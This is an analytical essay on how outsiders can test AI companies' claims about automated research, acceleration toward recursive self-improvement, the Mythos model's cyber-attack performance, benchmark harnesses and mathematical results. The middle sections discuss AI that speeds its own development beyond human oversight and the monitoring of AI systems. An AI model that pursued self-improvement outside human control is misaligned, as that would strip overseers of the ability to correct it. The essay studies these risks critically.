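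Even if agents had succeeded at 80% of those tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. The intern's definition includes longer tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI notes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so unaided success on such tasks is probably rarer still. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too and the definition allows for human direction, but it means that agents cannot reliably complete tasks of a few days on their own.

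OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose it classifies 100 sessions as 48 successes, 12 failures and 40 unclear cases. The reported success rate would be 80%, but the true rate could be from 48% to 88%. Research with an ambiguous result is more likely than a bug fix to be classified as unclear, and agents may also do worst at it.

In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A flat success rate can hide progress if researchers give a better agent harder work. OpenAI partly corrects for this by grouping tasks by difficulty, but the correction is only as accurate as its classifier's estimates of how long each task would have taken a person.

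Anthropic published a similar measure in June, but counted the agent as successful only if it finished without needing corrections. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. A Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded. The two companies' rates are not comparable, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even when a researcher had to step in.

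### Hours of machine work

Both companies also report how long their agents run. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher by usage consumed more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. Because these figures use customer prices, they do not measure what the work cost OpenAI or what it was worth.

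eWeek points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. An agent that tries ten wrong approaches before finding the right one logs more hours than a person who sees the answer at once.

A study that Anthropic published on 16 October gives similar figures and more detail about how a shortage of human time limits what agents add. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that agent hours at the company first exceeded human hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Sessions about setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. On some teams, reading everything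 that Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although it says that its available computing power had also grown. It sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of research work and found that output in every category had grown since January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

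The most persuasive item is that researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for technical help in one of their main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding the sessions where it helped colleagues with their experiments. People had no reason to stop asking for help just to improve a statistic, so this is good evidence that agents solve problems that colleagues used to solve. OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

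### Two tests of research skill

Anthropic has also tested separate parts of research. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

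The result depends on a clock and a set of fixed checks, which leaves little room for generous marking. The trend is meaningful because the task is the same each time. Outsiders could learn much the same thing by giving public models a similar task.

Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52 does not mean it can train its models 52 times faster, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If engineers had already made some code 40 times faster and the limit was 52, Claude could add only a factor of 1.3. Companies that spend billions on training have usually already fixed the easiest inefficiencies. The comparison with a person is also loose, since someone who spent a month on the problem instead of a day would presumably achieve a speedup well above 4 times. The test does show that Claude can run a long series of small experiments toward a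 goal that someone else has set, and that it became much better at this within a year.

Anthropic's second test concerns judgement, which is harder to score. The company collected real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had done badly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher's choice took the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the session before that choice and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

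Anthropic chose moments when it knew the researcher had gone wrong, and it says the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgement. It also ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

The two results together allow a rough calculation. If a fraction d of research decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model's suggestion would beat the human's in

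0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of cases. This exceeds one half only if d is above 0.68, so the model would win most of the time only if researchers took a detour at more than two out of every three decisions. (In some of the 80% of cases that the model did not win, its suggestion may have been as good as the researcher's.) An assistant like this could still be useful for second opinions, provided the researcher could tell which of its objections to accept.

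Anthropic used the second set to check whether a Claude judge favours Claude's suggestions. The 20% result shows that the judge does not favour them regardless of quality, but it could still favour them slightly in close cases. With 129 cases, the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the rise from 51% is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic calls the result "an early signal".

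### Whole research projects

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 comes closer to research as a whole. Its AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

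People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. Like the training-code test, the project gave the agents a score to improve, so they could try many ideas and keep whatever raised it. Much real research has no such score, and researchers have to argue about whether they have found anything.

*Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested that harder case by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and asking the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

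Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But these researchers knew the subject and were not selling the agents. Their verdict also fits what the companies report. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, and OpenAI says its staff judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic argues that this human advantage matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude does well. If so, agents could speed up a laboratory a good deal without being able to write an acceptable paper.

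### Whether the laboratory moves faster

Anthropic has been cautious in its safety documents about how much AI speeds up its research as a whole. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it.

In a safety report, though, the low estimate is also convenient for the developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating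 it completely.

METR then published its own estimate on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR calculated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

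METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed how uncertain that share was. 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. In informal Slack polls, some employees put their own gain from the latest model as high as twelvefold. Both figures can be right because, by Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on 45% of the work and none on the rest makes the whole 1.7 times as fast. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, which fits an index with most of the work at "collaborates" and none at full autonomy.

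METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up development further.

No automation share can show whether such gains would be self-reinforcing. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a second improvement r times as large, which produces a third r times as large as the second, and so on. If r is 0.5, the improvements shrink toward zero and add up to twice the first one. If r is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and development accelerates until something else, such as the supply of computer chips, limits it. An index of 26% is compatible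 with either case, because r depends both on how much of the work AI does and on how much harder each new improvement is to find.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely and say where they relied on redacted material. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure which was right. Even so, METR's estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's index as evidence of faster progress, because METR would probably have said so if it had found no acceleration. It had criticised Anthropic's evidence six months earlier, and in 2025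 it had published a trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

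## What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic addressed the same question in an amendment to its prospectus. It told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. A company files a prospectus, or Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. A false statement there can bring far heavier penalties than one in a blog post, so the prospectus is a useful check on what Anthropic has told other audiences.

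Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, published the prospectus on 26 October, and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the terms Anthropic proposed on 10 November. Anthropic and some existing shareholders would sell up to $64.4 billion of shares at $70 to $78 each, and business partners including Google and Nvidia would buy another $26 billion privately. The top price would value the company at about $1.02 trillion. Two weeks earlier, KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) had cited reports of a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

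### What a false statement to investors costs

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in such a sale sue if the company's filing contains an untrue statement about something important or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even if it was careful. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too unless they show that they investigated properly, so their lawyers ask for evidence behind each factual claim. Liability depends on the version in force when the sale goes ahead, so a company has good reason to correct its drafts.

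The rules for forecasts are looser, though less so for a company going public. In 1995 Congress protected companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings. Such a company can still rely on an older court doctrine, under which specific warnings beside a forecast may defeat a claim that it was misleading. Courts also disregard puffery, meaning praise too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. KJZZ quoted Anthropic's prediction that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did. That prediction is probably puffery and deserves about as much weight as an advertisement.

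These rules give a company reason to warn too much. Suppose its lawyers see a 1% chance that some danger will emerge after the sale and cut the share price by a third. Buyers of $64.4 billion of shares would lose about $21 billion, and could sue for much of it if the company had known of the danger and left it out. A 1% chance of that loss is an expected loss of about $215 million, while adding a warning takes a lawyer a few hours and perhaps makes some investors nervous. The lawyers would include the warning whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 50%, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about how likely the danger is.

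Exaggerating a statement about the past, by contrast, gives a company no protection. If Anthropic reported $17 billion of revenue but had earned $14 billion, every buyer would have grounds to sue. Some warnings also contain statements about the past, and US courts have let investors sue companies that warned something might happen when it already had. A risk warning is therefore much better evidence after a company changes "may" to "has".

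The SEC has also pursued companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had claimed its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders still needed human help. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that contract workers manually completed purchases he had told investors were completed by AI.

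The Presto and Nate cases both concerned how much work AI was doing, so a laboratory that invented an automation share for investors would be taking a real legal risk. But in those cases the SEC was challenging claims that the companies' own records could disprove. A true percentage based on a generous definition would be harder to challenge, and a figure such as Anthropic's 26% is more likely to have that problem than to be invented.

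### Revenue claims and the filed figures

The prospectus made it possible to test earlier claims about Anthropic's revenue. These claims used a run rate, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the run rate that Anthropic stated in May as $47 billion. The company later filed second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reported. Four times that is $46 billion. In August, Reuters cited one unnamed source who said the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Third-quarter revenue turned out to be about $17.0 billion, and four times that is $68 billion. (The multiplications are a check on the claims and do not appear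 in the filing.)

The July figure fits less well than it seems to. A 28-day measure at the end of July covers only that month, while the quarter's average reflects the level in mid-August. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* put growth between the two quarters at 47%, or about 14% a month. If growth was steady, July's annualized revenue would have been about $60 billion, and the source's figure would be perhaps 9% too high. Sales may instead have grown quickly in early summer and then slowed, in which case the source was right.

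Either way, the claims were close to the filed figures. A company that routinely inflated its revenue would have been much further off. In May, though, Anthropic was about to submit its draft prospectus and knew that filed figures would follow. The result is a reason to trust the company on numbers it expects an auditor to check, but a weaker reason to trust its statements about automation, which no auditor checks.

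Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's revenue in the same way. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources in putting its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. About six weeks earlier, another report had put it at a little over $40 billion. Altman has ruled out a share sale this year, so outsiders will have to wait for filed accounts that could show whether either report was right.

Even with filed accounts, critics and promoters of Anthropic can each find accurate figures that support their case. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of its revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put the adjusted operating margin for the same quarter at 11%, a profit of about $1.9 billion. An adjusted figure leaves out costs that the company considers unrepresentative. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months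 of the year was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of this was an accounting charge, mostly on notes that investors can convert into shares. These notes become a larger liability as the company's value rises, so the company's rising value increased its reported loss.

The October version of the prospectus left blanks where third-quarter revenue should have been, and some observers suspected Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. Growth had indeed fallen from 144% in the second quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million had become a loss. But as the National Law Review pointed out, a company that wanted to hide the quarter could have stopped at the June figures instead of leaving blanks. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too little time to prepare the results to the standard a prospectus requires.

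Anthropic filled in most of the blanks a week later, but this is weak evidence about its candour because the SEC's rules left it hardly any choice. A company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so Anthropic had to wait until 10 November to start. Its June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November, and it could hardly have completed the sale between those dates. Investors therefore got the disappointing quarter on a date that Anthropic did not control. No such rule covers its automation index or its estimates of how fast research is moving.

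### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic has told several audiences how AI affects its research, and its wording changed considerably between August and November. The changes concern a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest model does not seem close to doing. The other is a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff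 or computing power, caused a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Anthropic can meet this second test by either observing or expecting the doubling. AI does not have to produce the whole effect. If models improved twice as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the doubling could still count, even though AI alone would have made progress only 1.8 times as fast.

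Anthropic made five statements that bear on the threshold in about three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress was faster by less than a factor of 2 |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress was at least 1.5 times as fast |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
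| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected |

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the figure for Opus 5.5. Zinner's account gives the other wording, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also describes the change between the two amendments.

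No two of these statements directly contradict each other. "At least 1.5" allows for 2. The Mythos card covers one released model, while the second amendment covers the company's overall progress and models that do not exist yet. Zinner concludes that both can be true. But someone who read only the system card on Monday 9 November would have got a very different impression from someone who read only the prospectus on Tuesday.

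The estimates also cover different models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* adds that three of these had finished training between July and October. Much of the rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 could therefore come from adding newer models to the calculation, so it does not show that research sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

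Whether 1.9 falls short of the threshold depends on the baseline. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period that METR used for comparison. If that help had made progress 6% faster, the pace in October 2026 would have crossed the threshold, at just over twice what it would have been without AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had other causes, which would leave the figure at 1.9.

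Benchmark results also arrive late, which is a fair reason to let expectations count. If a laboratory's research doubled in pace on 1 July, a measurement for the calendar year would show a speed-up of only 1.5, because half the year was at the old pace. A company that waited for a full year at double speed would apply its safeguards months after it needed them.

Anthropic admitted to this kind of delay in the prospectus. In October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. A cautious lawyer would include a warning like October's in any case, but the November addition describes something that happened. It also weakens the company's earlier assurances that it was below the threshold. The SEC's staff may have asked for the change, since they often comment on drafts, or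 Anthropic's lawyers may have worried about presenting a past failure as a mere possibility. Either way, the company had little reason to invent the failure.

The August risk report shows how much a true but imprecise statement can leave out. The public version gave the acceleration only as less than a factor of 2, the threshold at which Anthropic's policy imposed new duties on the company. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The imprecise wording suited Anthropic because it did not show how close the reported figures were to the threshold.

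### How much the November finding proves

The statement of 10 November reports that Anthropic made a determination and forecasts that AI will produce, or is already producing, a doubling in pace. An outsider can be nearly certain that Anthropic made the determination, because inventing one would expose the company to lawsuits for no obvious gain. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a filing is not false merely because it turns out wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion.

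Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for such models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers as reasons for the redactions. Both are reasonable, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the forecasts were made carefully or hastily.

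McCandlish also promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. The finding appeared in the prospectus first, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Legal caution explains the placement better than a desire for publicity, which would presumably have led Anthropic to announce the finding more prominently than in a revised paragraph about risks. METR had just published its estimate, and Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had said that the threshold seemed to her already crossed. After that, it would have been risky to sell shares while stating that no current model had been found to exceed it.

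If Anthropic changed its wording partly because of METR's report, the new wording is not independent evidence, and an outsider who has already taken account of METR's 1.9 figure should change their view only a little further. The finding does show that the company's managers, who can see the forecasts, were unwilling to tell investors that METR was wrong.

Anthropic's admission that it has crossed the threshold would be stronger evidence if it had triggered demanding measures. Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and an ambitious programme of security research, but Anthropic said in the amendment that it was still evaluating the implications. It had also dropped its earlier pledge to stop training at such a point, as Semafor reported, so the admission has less serious consequences than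 it once would have. Anthropic has postponed training its next flagship model from November to January, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, but Amodei said that no specific incident or weakness had prompted the delay.

### The research loop as a business plan

Anthropic presents faster research to investors as both an opportunity and a danger. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. On his reading, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

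In the prospectus's warnings, Anthropic is less confident that it can carry out the same plan safely. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* summarises the 2 November version, in which Anthropic told investors that faster research could outrun its ability to develop and test safeguards. It did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new generations of models by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control. In a letter to investors, the founders also accepted that safe development might require slower gains in capability.

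This warning is somewhat more credible than the standard ones because it is an awkward thing to tell investors. It is also specific, and the danger it describes arises from Anthropic's own strategy. But the warning protects Anthropic if something goes wrong, so the company's lawyers would probably have wanted it even if they thought the danger was small.

Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic played the danger down. The October filing did refer to "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", but he found such mentions brief and impersonal, and he thought the filing treated making AI systems behave as intended mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Mowshowitz believes that AI could well kill everyone, so he would probably find the tone of most prospectuses too calm. He was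 also writing before the two amendments strengthened the warnings about acceleration.

His reading need not conflict with the incentive to over-warn, because a warning can protect a company without being vivid. A short, dry paragraph suits both the lawyers, who need the document to describe the danger in reasonably specific terms, and the people selling the shares, who would rather the danger did not dominate it.

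Anthropic wrote about extinction in more muted terms in its prospectus than its chief executive does in his essays. This is moderately good evidence against critics' accusation that the company talks about catastrophe to attract investors. If Anthropic believed such talk raised its share price, the prospectus was the obvious place for it, because every serious buyer's advisers would read it. However, a prospectus is a dry document whatever the company believes.

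The share price doesn't clearly show how investors took the warnings. Anthropic published its price range on the same day as the finding on the threshold, and the range valued the company at about half the $2 trillion that some reports had mentioned. But investors had already been pressing for a lower price. According to Asianet Newsable, they cited unsettled markets, too much existing exposure to AI, political opposition to data centres, and doubts about when the large technology companies would profit from AI. Anthropic had also just disclosed slower growth and nearly $900 billion of spending commitments, some of which run until 2045. Commitments that large make sense only if demand for its models keeps growing very quickly, so the company has a strong reason to persuade investors that its research will keep accelerating, whether or not they worry about the consequences.

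## Capability claims that outsiders were able to test

Outsiders can test a finished model, repeat a benchmark or check a mathematical proof, but they cannot check Anthropic's forecasts about its research. In 2025 and 2026, developers made striking claims about models, benchmark results and proofs, and outsiders could examine many of them within days or weeks.

### Models too dangerous for wide release

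In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fluent English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. When it published the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anyone could then see that GPT-2 wrote as well as OpenAI had claimed, but the quality of its writing could not confirm OpenAI's forecast of how people would use it.

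Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company gave the model only to selected partners because it thought the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling.

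Willison, a software developer, thought Anthropic's restriction on Mythos was necessary. Sceptics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called the alarm misplaced. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion about whether it was all marketing, in which people recalled GPT-2. InfoQ also quoted a comment that Mythos might be extremely expensive and not good enough at other work. If so, Anthropic would have lost few sales by withholding it, and the restriction would be weak evidence that the model was dangerous.

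According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted an independent check of Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received early access to Mythos. AISI had run the same security tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the most demanding test the model passed was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

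Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase could be luck. But *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

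Mythos stood out much less on short, separate exercises. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that it passed more than 85% of the tasks at one of the easier levels, about as many as other leading models. Someone who tested it only on such tasks might have concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not tell how well the model would do against a well-defended network, because the simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It also expected the model to do better with more computing power than the test allowed, so the results could understate the model's abilities as well as overstate them. The test did not cover Anthropic's claim about thousands of flaws in real software, which the people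 who maintain that software are best placed to confirm.

AISI therefore confirmed a large gain in capability, but not that the model was too dangerous to sell. That conclusion also depends on who would use the model and how soon they could get something similar elsewhere. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos, had substantially exceeded AISI's trend for cyber capabilities. In February AISI had estimated that these capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, so Anthropic could delay even a real danger only briefly by holding back its own model.

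### One benchmark, two scores

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 test with a score of 99.9%, which would leave the test almost no room to measure further progress. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline.

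ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Each score used a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness had held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The alternative harness keeps the reasoning from one action to the next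 and summarises the record when it grows too long.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the memory features at the lowest setting than without them at the highest. OpenAI reports the best result at any setting, which raises the right-hand column's average by about 1.5 points. This practice probably also explains why a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort.

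There is a reasonable case for each harness. OpenAI's products retain reasoning, so the higher score is closer to what customers get, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize wants every company's models to use the same interface, and it believes a future AI as capable as people should be able to succeed with that interface.

OpenAI's claim to have saturated the test is accurate for the harness it used, and a footnote in the announcement discloses the change of settings. But its comparison with other models is misleading, because its table puts Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that Sol scored on the standard harness. The 92-point gap therefore reflects both a better model and the added memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, a gap of 55 points. With the memory features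 on, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test in July, which would make the gap about 62 points, although that test used the public games instead of the semi-private set. Astra is much better than Sol by either comparison. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures without the caveat.

A good harness can also greatly raise the score of another company's model. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Near-perfect scores therefore depend partly on the surrounding software, and OpenAI's table does not show how Astra would compare with a rival that had the same help.

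ARC Prize called Astra a noticeable step change in what leading models can do. It declined to call the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of the world, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

OpenAI's announcement is harder to check where OpenAI alone ran the test. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes misleading claims, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours of publication and later returned to 4.2%. A rival's mathematics score dropped by nearly ten points and then recovered half of them. Some of the changes went against Astra, and OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike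 Hardy, found that the system card did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. The difference between the two rates could be chance if the test had 200 items, since it would amount to about four answers, but with 20,000 items it would be 440 answers, and something in the method must have changed.

OpenAI also called Astra the world's most intelligent model. The same announcement lists an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7. Astra led on many other tests, so whether the claim holds depends on which tests a reader cares about.

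### Solutions to open mathematical problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues online. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom objected at once, explaining that "open" in his catalogue meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

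GPT-5's literature search was useful because relevant papers can be hard to find when authors use different terms for the same idea. But readers took "found" to mean that GPT-5 had worked out the answers itself. According to The Decoder, one of the OpenAI researchers knew what GPT-5 had contributed and used the ambiguous phrase anyway. The announcement was discredited within days because the one person who knew exactly what "open" meant on the website read it.

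By the following summer OpenAI had stronger evidence. In May 2026 it published an AI-generated disproof of a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. On 1 August it announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results from Astra, a system it had not yet released. The ten results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

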